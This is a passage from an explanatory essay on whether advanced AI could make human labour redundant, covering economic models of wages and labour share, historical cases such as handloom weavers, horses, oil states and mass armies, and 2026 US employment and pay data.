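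In one illustration, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%. At that point, one task in eleven still requires a person, but there are more than enough people to do those tasks.

Investment can prevent the collapse. If the economy builds machines fast enough, workers have more equipment to complement them and labour stays scarce. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and simulate how it might go:

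- If automation continues at its traditional pace and some tasks always remain out of reach, output and wages both grow by roughly 2% a year.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

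If the model includes a fixed resource such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years and then fall, even in the first scenario. Automating research pushes wages up, because faster technological progress raises the return to every input, including labour. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two effects in one model, so they cannot say which would be larger.

A collapse in wages is compatible with Restrepo's proof because the two use different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages after full automation are the same as they would be if machines did nothing, so Restrepo's condition only just holds. The collapse is a fall from the high wages of partial automation, and their simulations start with machines already doing about 61% of tasks. Workers could end up no worse off than in a world without machines but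 much worse off than they were the year before. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise the same problem in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo. Even if workers gain between no automation and full automation, they may not gain from here on.

It is less clear how far wages would fall. Trammell argues that the level they reach in Korinek and Suh's calculation depends on an arbitrary choice about what to hold constant as machines become perfect substitutes for people, and that a different, equally defensible choice could give almost any answer. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the choice he and Suh made. The model is therefore poor evidence of how far wages would fall, though it is still good evidence that they could rise first.

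Restrepo expects the speed of the change to depend on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, employers automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If the limit is software, a breakthrough can replace people at once, and pay drops suddenly for anyone whose last remaining task is automated.

A government could deliberately slow automation. Korinek and Suh calculate a pace that would keep wages growing indefinitely, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output, eventually nearly all of it.

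### Models from 2026

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more hopeful about the near future. They prove that, with competition and constant returns to scale, wages peak at a particular level of labour's share of income, which depends on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that labour's share is still above this level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise wages there. Wages would stop rising once the share fell to that level, so their result is compatible with a later collapse in wages.

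*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, covers only the years to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and the economy grows by 15% a year. The labour share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, but wages in all other jobs are 34% higher. Workers such as electricians do well partly because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

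Workers also contribute savings, and *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines how long automation would depend on those savings. They help to pay for the machines that replace workers, so automation can undermine its own funding if it cuts wages too quickly. "Breakaway" is the point where income from machines generates enough saving to pay for further automation. After that, the economy can do without workers' money as well as their work, which removes one more reason to take account of them.

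Edhan and Hellman also find that job losses can shrink total labour income while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. A country's average wage could therefore look healthy even if very few people had jobs.

### Goods that people want from other people

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can replace every kind of work. Their main example is sport, where spectators care about human struggle and achievement, so it is hard to imagine a machine equivalent of an athlete. They admit that this might matter little for growth, since the economy can expand without limit as long as machines can do enough of the other tasks. But it could greatly affect who receives the income.

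A simple example in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), another essay by Trammell, shows how great. People get satisfaction from machine-made goods, K, and from human services, L, according to

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one, so nobody has a strong preference for human services. With L fixed at 1, people spend about 9% of their money on human services when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. The share rises because people already have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, while a concert is worth as much as ever. The labour share goes to one in this model and to zero in Restrepo's, although machines are equally good at making things in both. The results differ because enough compute can replace the concert in Restrepo's model.

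The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move in this direction. Imas's "relational sector" is work in which the person doing it is part of what the customer pays for, such as teaching, nursing, hospitality and craft. Starbucks tried running its cafés with more machines and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. Richer American households also spend disproportionately on eating out, entertainment and education. In an experiment with art prints, being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work but only 21% to that of AI-generated work. Imas still thinks labour's share of income may shrink, though not to zero, and that poorer countries that export commodities may not benefit.

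These findings support the view that people will still pay for some human work. They are weaker evidence that human work will keep a large share of income, because they come from people choosing among goods that exist now. A commenter on Imas's essay compares this to studying a rich person in medieval England to predict how an American on $40,000 a year spends money today.

Trammell doubts that human services will keep the labour share high. Beaches and historical artefacts are scarce too, and could absorb the spending instead. Time is also limited, so every hour at a concert is an hour away from something machines may have made far more enjoyable. Above all, inventors keep finding new things to sell. Nobody else can make original Coca-Cola, but its share of American soda sales has fallen from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth now because so many other drinks have appeared. Human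 identity might be a stronger brand than Coca-Cola, though, since people still pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play better.

Even a large relational sector might not support most workers, because a few famous entertainers could collect much of the money. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that proof of human involvement will become a luxury status symbol, which suggests a market that serves mainly the rich. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) warns that a premium on human care might never reach the women, migrants and low-paid workers who provide most of it.

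Societies could also reserve some jobs for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Enough of them would keep labour scarce and wages rising. But if machines were shown to be fairer judges than people, defendants might reasonably object to being sentenced by a person just to preserve a human job.

### What the models can and cannot settle

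Models like these are most useful for testing arguments. They show that machines that can do every job need not cause mass unemployment, and that comparative advantage does not guarantee decent pay. They also distinguish wages from the labour share, which people often conflate in public debate. But they cannot predict which scenario will happen. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls predictions of output after AGI "radically assumption-sensitive", and the labour shares of 1% and 99% above support this. Korinek, Jones and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

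The supply of compute is one of the most important assumptions. Restrepo assumes it grows without limit, but Thompson and colleagues argue that it might level off. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms can compensate for slower chips, and between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Thompson and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to run into limits as well. If compute in the worked example stopped growing at 900, the labour share would stay at 10% permanently. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than machines for decades in many visual tasks that machines can already do, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

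The models are less useful for understanding power. Restrepo assumes that workers receive the full value of what they add, which is why total wages stay at 100 in every row of the table. Thompson and colleagues object that the owners of AI companies could become rich enough to dominate politics and change how income is shared. Restrepo suggests a universal income or public ownership of compute, but the model doesn't include a government that could adopt either.

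Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo's measure of output combines what the economy produces with how much consumers benefit from it. Growth in the model is therefore good for people by definition. Kulveit and colleagues fear an economy that keeps growing while it serves people less and less. Restrepo's model cannot be used to test that fear because its assumptions rule out such an economy.

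## What history shows about those whose work was replaced

Economic models of AGI give very different answers depending on their assumptions, so it is worth looking at history too. Machines have been replacing people at work for more than two centuries, and most people now live longer, earn more and still have jobs. This history is evidence about whether the economy will keep needing human work. Oil states and conscript armies are a better test of whether people keep their influence once rulers stop needing them.

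### The case for optimism

Global life expectancy at birth rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data. Michail Moatsos (2021), in the second volume of the OECD's *How Was Life?*, estimated that the share of the world's people living in extreme poverty fell from about three-quarters in 1820 to about a tenth in 2018. In Britain, the first industrial country, the average real wage (what a wage can buy) rose by 123% between 1840 and 1900, according to figures in Allen (2009), *Engels' pause*. Vaccines, sewers, schools and trade unions contributed to these gains, but societies as poor as those of 1820 could hardly have paid for all of that without machines.

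Predictions of mass unemployment have a poor record. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) describes how fears of automation ran high in 1927, 1964 and 1982. In 1964 a group of scientists and social theorists warned President Lyndon Johnson that computer-controlled production would need less and less human labour. In 1982 US unemployment passed 10%, after rising from one business cycle to the next, and the Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief expected worse. Unemployment has mostly stayed far below that level since, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay by an economist who writes as Tim H. Median real wages did not fall as Leontief feared, but they have risen little above their 1979 level.

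When John Maynard Keynes coined the phrase "technological unemployment" around 1930, he expected such unemployment to be a temporary phase of adjustment. He thought the lasting effect would be a much shorter working week. Even so, people often list him among the failed prophets because of the phrase.

For a while, working hours fell as Keynes had predicted. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, noted that the average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, while young people spent longer at school. Machines reduced the need for labour, and people took part of the reduction as free time. Then the decline stopped, and the normal week was still 41.8 hours in 1977. Because hours had fallen, full employment in the early twentieth century does not show that the economy still needed as much work from each person.

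The best evidence on new kinds of work comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and clerks match each description to an index of roughly 30,000 titles. The Census Bureau adds a title when enough people write in a job that doesn't fit any existing one. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and discarded new titles that only reworded old ones. "Airplane designer" appears in the 1950 edition, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

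This estimate is rough because the census does not report how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if half the titles in an occupation were new, half its workers held them. Restaurants also employed sommeliers long before 2010, but too few for the index to include the title. Much of the new work is a more specialised version of old work. The index cannot show how many kinds of work have disappeared, because the Bureau doesn't systematically delete old titles.

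The same research helps to explain where new work comes from. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of what people in each occupation do and produce. Inventions that improve an occupation's product, such as a better solar cell, lead to new job titles and more employment, while those that take over workers' tasks, such as a mail-sorting machine, reduce employment and do not lead to new titles. To check that the inventions were causing these changes, they traced the patents back to breakthroughs about twenty years earlier, and the pattern held.

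Automation therefore does not automatically create new work. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then it has mostly been in well-paid professions and, for people without a college education, in low-paid personal and health services. Automation also seems to have cut demand for labour more sharply since 1980, without a matching increase in the demand created by other inventions, though Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too crude to settle this.

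### Weavers and wages in early industrial Britain

Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. Many spinners lost their trade, but the cheap yarn created more work for weavers, and handloom weaving was easy to learn and could be done at home. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes the years from about 1780 to 1800 as a golden age for weavers. Economists who had watched this happen could reasonably conclude that displaced workers would always find other work. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

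By then power looms were spreading, and the weavers had no comparable trade to move into. Handloom cotton workers earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 by 1820, as Knowable Magazine reports, and their real wages more than halved. Over a few decades, several hundred thousand skilled weavers were replaced by a smaller number of factory workers, who earned less and did more dangerous work. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. He wrote in a letter that there would be no demand for labour if machinery could do all the work that labour did. Restrepo's model suggests that some demand might remain, because a worker could still save some compute, but Ricardo had already seen why the spinners' good luck might not be repeated.

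The weavers could do little about it. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. In the Peterloo Massacre of August 1819, the authorities used force to break up a demonstration for political reform by perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers share in higher productivity only if machines come with new tasks for people and workers have enough power to claim their part. New tasks did not become widespread until after about 1850, when a weaver who was 25 in 1806 would have been nearly 70.

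Economic historians disagree about whether the average worker did badly too. On Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. Allen named the first period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s. Allen argues that new inventions made capital more valuable and roughly doubled the rate of profit. Owners invested much of the profit, and wages caught up once there was enough capital for the new technology. Allen's account resembles the race between automation and investment that Korinek and Suh describe.

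Newer data make the pause look much milder. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) found that output per worker rose only about 16% between 1770 and 1820, while real earnings rose about 12%. A wider gap opened after 1820, but most of it had closed by 1850. Crafts also found that labour's share of national income hardly changed. Allen had adjusted wages for the prices of what workers bought, but labour's share depends on the prices of what they made, and British exports such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper. Profits' share of income did rise, mostly at the expense of landlords.

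Crafts thinks wages grew slowly because productivity grew slowly, at a little under 0.4% a year before 1830, while the population grew by more than 1% a year. In earlier centuries, population growth that fast would have been expected to cut wages by about a quarter. The economist Gregory Clark is even more optimistic and thinks workers gained more than owners, but Allen and Crafts both prefer less favourable wage data.

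*Position*, the paper on token taxes, cites Engels' pause as a warning that living standards could "plummet" for the average worker for 40 years. Neither set of figures supports that. The average wage stagnated or rose slowly, while weavers' wages plummeted. Crafts concludes that the industrial revolution is not an example of rapid labour-saving progress reducing labour's share of income. This should also trouble optimists, because if the industrial revolution was a slow change, the eventual recovery of wages is weak evidence about how people would cope with a fast one.

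### The worker that did become redundant

Until about 1900, demand for horses held up or grew as new machines arrived. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains that a machine that replaced horses in one task made them more useful in another. A horse can pull about 50 times as much cargo in a canal boat as in a cart, so canals made transport cheaper and increased trade. England's demand for horses held up as a result, although some people had expected canals to put them out of work. The railway between Liverpool and Manchester reduced the daily coaches between them from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

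Over several decades, the internal combustion engine replaced horses and mules in nearly all tasks. American farms had almost 26 million of the animals in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of about 87%, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959). A 1915 tractor brochure assured farmers that some horses would always be necessary for light jobs, and even in 1940 most farms had horses or mules and no tractor. In 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked their horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days. Slaughterhouses took 6% of the animals that left farms in 1940 and about 40% from 1948 to 1958, mostly for dog and cat food.

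Comparative advantage did not save horses, because they cost money to keep. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor has time to haul another 10 ton-miles. The farmer gains only if that extra hauling earns more than the horse costs to keep. Hay halved in price between 1910 and 1930, but horses also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time. Feeding horses and mules also took up about 93 million acres of American cropland in 1915, according to *Reshaping the Landscape*.

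A reader of the horse essay suggested that horses also became less useful without getting weaker. Towns rebuilt their roads for cars, and soon there was nowhere to tie up a horse outside a shop. Something similar could happen to a person whose job is mainly dealing with colleagues, if AI systems replaced most of those colleagues.

Leontief used the horse as a warning for workers from 1966 onwards, and in 1979 he used the same example to show how productivity statistics can mislead. If the harvest stays the same while the number of horses falls each year, the harvest per horse rises, so the horses appear more and more productive until none are left. Growing output per worker is therefore poor evidence that employers need workers more.

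Most economists reject the comparison between workers and horses. *You are not a horse* objects that horses basically had one job. It also points out that demand for human labour would fall to zero only if none of the money anyone spent reached a human worker at any stage of production. But demand for horses did not fall to zero either, and 87% of them were still lost. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* applies the usual reassurance to horses. The reassurance is that cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on other things, which creates new jobs, and an economist in 1900 could have used it to conclude that horses would always have work.

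People differ from horses in more important ways than the number of jobs they can do. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) points out that people can own capital, vote and revolt, and that they want some services from other people. It says Leontief missed a number of these differences, which is a little unfair, since he wrote in 1979 that human beings, unlike horses, can reason and vote. The column *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) quotes his remark that horses with a vote might have got "the necessary appropriation from Congress".

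Such an appropriation might look like Alaska's permanent fund. Alaskans voted two to one to put part of the state's oil revenue into the fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. Votes matter more than ownership for most people, because the poorer half of the population has generally owned only about 5% of all wealth. Votes can protect people's incomes after machines take their jobs, but their work would still not be needed. The horse is therefore a fair warning about the work claim, but not a guide to how people might lose their influence, since horses never had any.

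### Rulers who live on oil

If people have influence only while their rulers need them, governments funded by oil should be less democratic than others. Ross (2001) tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, controlling for income and other differences. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but other commodities did not. This fits the theory fairly well, since crops usually take far more workers than oil wells do.

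Ross found some support for three explanations:

- governments with oil money keep taxes low and buy support with jobs and public spending;
- they can afford stronger security forces;
- growth based on oil does not bring the education and specialised work that help people to organise.

Ross's first explanation counts against one prediction of the intelligence curse, that rulers would spend little on people they no longer needed. Rulers might spend quite a lot to keep people quiet, and citizens would then lose power in relative rather than absolute terms.

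But oil may not be the cause of authoritarian rule. Some countries could have been authoritarian long before they found oil, for reasons that comparing countries with one another would miss. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back as far as 1800. They adjusted for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all countries in the same year. Countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on natural resources, and some tests suggested they became slightly more democratic.

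Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that the long time span hides a change in who received the money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of the oil, and it made dictatorships less likely to become democratic only after that. The distinction is sensible, because a government can't live on profits it doesn't receive. Still, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy. In Latin America, the relationship even seems to be the reverse. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports research by Thad Dunning showing that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic than their neighbours on average, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil.

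Oil income has probably helped some dictators stay in power since the 1970s. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker, and Norway is the usual counterexample. Norway discovered its first large oilfield in 1969, after more than eighty years of parliamentary government. It already had political parties, courts, unions and a competent civil service through which people could dispute how the money was used. The government saves most of its oil revenue in a public fund and limits how much of it enters the budget each year.

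This supports building strong institutions before the money arrives, although they are no guarantee. Venezuela was also a democracy when oil prices soared in the 1970s, and its elected leaders dismantled that democracy after 1999. The Norwegian state has also always depended on its citizens, most of whom work outside the oil industry and pay tax on what they earn. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a windfall, but nobody knows how its politics would work if the state needed neither its citizens' work nor their taxes.

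Being needed is also not enough to give people influence. Foreign workers do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but have almost no political rights, while citizens receive generous benefits. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the people they enslaved. Law and force can keep people powerless even when others depend on them. Perhaps law could also protect people's influence once they are no longer needed, but the oil states have not tested that.

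### Soldiers, votes and taxes

Rulers have also needed people to fight. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the size of armies in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They argue that railways made huge armies practical in the nineteenth century by letting governments move and supply them, and that guided weapons later made such armies less useful. So military technology first increased rulers' need for ordinary men and then reduced it.

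*War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), by Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, offers a theory of how this could have spread the vote. A mass army fights well only if its soldiers have something to fight for, so an elite that faces a serious foreign threat may share income with them. It may even hand over power, since democracy makes the promise of a better life more credible. Britain's 1918 reform fits the theory. Near the end of the First World War, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to servicemen from 19, and to many women over 30.

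The link between war and voting is plausible, but there are plenty of exceptions. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime, and Tsarist Russia called up millions of men in the First World War without sharing much power with them. Other pressures, including fear of revolution, also often came at the same time as war.

The evidence on taxes is easier to interpret, because some countries raised mass armies while others stayed neutral. Scheve and Stasavage collected two centuries of tax rates from twenty countries for *Taxing the Rich* (2016). In the First World War, countries that mobilised their populations raised taxes on the highest incomes much more than countries that did not. In the United States the top rate rose from 7% to 77%. Scheve and Stasavage think the main reason was a sense of fairness, as people felt that if the state could conscript poor men, it should also take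 more of rich men's money. Ordinary people gained from being needed partly because it gave them a good argument, not only because they could threaten to withhold their service.

The period after conscription is more relevant to AI. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and nobody lost the vote as a result. But the top income tax rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. Rights that are hard to repeal may outlast the need that helped to create them, while policies that a legislature can easily change may not. However, the government still needed the former conscripts as workers and taxpayers.

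### Which past cases are most like AI?

Every earlier wave of machines left many tasks that people could do better or more cheaply. Suppose one person believes that people will always find new work, whatever machines can do. Another believes that people will find new work until machines can do nearly everything. Bayes's rule shows how much the historical record should change the odds between these two views:

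new odds = old odds × P(record | "always") ÷ P(record | "until")

People's success in finding new work over the past two centuries is about equally likely under both views, so it leaves the odds between them roughly unchanged. Horses had an equally good record in 1900, before motor vehicles replaced most of them, so another century of the same experience would not help us decide between the two views either.

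The historical record is more useful against claims that a machine able to replace human labour has already arrived. "The Triple Revolution", the 1964 letter, claimed that computers were already making human labour unnecessary, and it was wrong by at least sixty years. Its mistake is a good reason to distrust confident dates for the arrival of such a machine, but not a reason to expect plenty of human work afterwards. Only evidence about current AI systems can show how close such a machine is.

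What history suggests about AI depends on which past cases it is compared with. New technologies in general provide thousands of cases, and nearly all of them left most people with work. But AI may instead belong with machines that could do almost everything a particular worker did. The main example is the replacement of horses, and the outcome for them was terrible. Philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference class problem. A larger group provides more data, but the data help only if the past cases resemble AI in the way that matters.

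Whether this history applies to AI probably depends on why displaced workers found new jobs. Autor and colleagues found that new work appears where inventions or rising demand make human expertise more valuable. An AI that could quickly learn any new job would weaken that connection, even if it created as many new products as electricity did. For such an AI, what happened to horses is a better guide than what happened after the spinning machine. But one example is very little evidence, and unlike horses, people have other ways of making a living and defending themselves. If AI leaves many tasks to people, the ordinary history of technology is still the better guide.

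Pessimists can also extrapolate badly. Jedlička warns against treating present trends and attitudes as fixed, because many past trends have reversed. Historical comparisons can suggest what to look for, but AI need not repeat any of them. Jedlička borrows an image from Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which an invention opens a door and people then decide whether to go through it. Horses had no say when farmers replaced them, but people can still decide whether to adopt AI, although they may have little choice if their competitors already have.

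### Why survival proves less than it seems to

The historical record is least useful for judging whether humanity could die out, because people can only read history if humanity has survived. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

Imagine 1,000 planets that each invent three dangerous technologies, one after another. If each technology has a 50% chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 125 planets survive all three. If the chance is 1%, about 970 survive. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet can say that their people have survived every dangerous technology they invented.

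People disagree about how much comfort the historians should take from their survival. Some argue that it is still evidence of low risk, since far more planets survive when the risk is low. Others argue that it should not change the historians' estimate, since they could not have observed anything else. Either way, the problem mainly affects disasters that leave no witnesses. Mass unemployment or the loss of democracy would leave many witnesses, so the problem does not explain away the optimists' evidence on jobs and wages.

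Long survival can still provide some evidence about old dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019) concluded from the at least 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Asteroids and volcanoes were a danger throughout that time, but nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years. If they had carried a 1% risk of extinction every year, humanity would still have had a 45% chance of surviving until now. Advanced AI has existed for much less time than nuclear weapons, so surviving it so far is even weaker evidence that it is safe.

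## What job and pay data show so far

New machines have always cost some people their jobs, so layoffs alone would not show that the economy had begun to do without human work. In ordinary disruption, some occupations shrink while others grow, and most people who lose one job eventually find another. If human work were becoming redundant, the data should look different:

- labour's share of income falls and does not recover;
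- employment falls in most occupations at once;
- people who lose their jobs find no new kind of work;
- pay for skilled work falls, because machines supply the same skill more cheaply.

The most detailed data on whether human workers are becoming redundant come from the United States. Labour's share of income there is at a record low, though it began falling long before generative AI. Young people are getting fewer jobs in the occupations whose work AI can most easily do, but older workers in those occupations are not losing theirs. There is less evidence on displaced workers and skilled workers' pay.

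### A record-low labour share

In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 53.0% of what American businesses outside farming produced, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). This measure no longer matches the steady 60% that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

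US workers' share of GDP began falling before November 2022, when ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to generative AI, came out, so ChatGPT cannot have started the decline. In *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, McGeever blames employees' weaker bargaining power, globalisation and technological change in general.

Labour's share of income falls when pay grows more slowly than output per hour. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.1% and hourly pay by only 1.0% after inflation. But if machines were already replacing people on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast, since businesses would need fewer hours of work for the same output. It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947, and total hours worked have risen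 slightly. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the surprising productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

### Fewer first jobs

The strongest evidence that AI may already be affecting employment concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates a study first published in August 2025. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how easily a language model could do their tasks and divides the ranking into fifths. Software developers are in the most exposed fifth and cleaners in the least exposed.

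Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. The exposed occupations therefore employ 19% fewer young people than they would have if they had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The gap among young people opened because employers hired fewer newcomers, not because they pushed young workers out. Departures fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere.

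Employment also seems to depend on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether Claude users mostly hand tasks over to the model or work through them with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over, and this relationship weakened steadily with age. Where users tend to work with the model, employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 gained slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and makes knowledge gained on the job more useful.

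### Could something else explain the gap?

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates usually reduce hiring. The pandemic had also recently disrupted young graduates' education and moved much office work into people's homes, where beginners may be harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether the gap disappeared after adjusting for such differences between occupations. They compared the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth, in firms with records going back to 2018.

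| Adjustment | Employment gap for ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three together | −8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, partly because the jobs hit hardest by high rates, such as construction, are mostly ones that AI cannot do. The measure of sensitivity to rates is based on changes before 2020, though, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero. But AI may be affecting graduates because it can do what universities teach. If so, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the true figure is closer to the top of the table.

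The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause, as the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) suggests. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations but that the fall began in 2022. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. In the payroll data, young people's employment in these occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022, but the end of the boom does not explain the 17 points that followed.

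A bigger problem is that the gap between 2022 and 2024 was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a national survey. A gap of 2.2 points is small enough to be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, at about 23 and 21 points. They disagree mainly on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations doing better. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference. Young people may also be finding similar jobs at small or new firms, which the payroll sample mostly misses.

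Several studies of the whole workforce find little or no effect. According to Brookings, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less among workers in highly exposed occupations than among others. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work in which Chandar, who also co-wrote the payroll study, found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations. Both studies used the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey too small to give reliable figures for narrow groups of young workers. Their results are compatible with the payroll findings, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample. Unemployment figures also don't count graduates who wanted software jobs but took other work, such as in a café.

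AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some kinds of office work, though perhaps by no more than half the headline figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

### People out of work, and the pay of people in work

American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, but only because 178,000 people left the workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. They have added an average of 70,000 a month in 2026, compared with 9,700 in 2025 and 166,000 in 2023 and 2024. Slow job growth is less alarming now because lower immigration and the retirement of baby boomers leave fewer people looking for work. Some economists think the country could now keep unemployment steady while adding almost no jobs.

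These totals don't show what happens to people whose work a machine has taken over. The closest substitute is long-term unemployment. About 1.9 million Americans, 28% of the unemployed, have been out of work for at least 27 weeks. The research arm of the job site Indeed, cited in Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026), says this is the highest share outside a recession since 1950.

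The record long-term share of unemployment sounds worse than it is, because part of the rise comes from fewer people losing their jobs. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) reports that the number of people unemployed for less than five weeks has fallen by 623,000 in a year. If those people were still among the unemployed, the long-term share would be about 25%. Still, someone who does lose a job may struggle to find another while so few employers are hiring.

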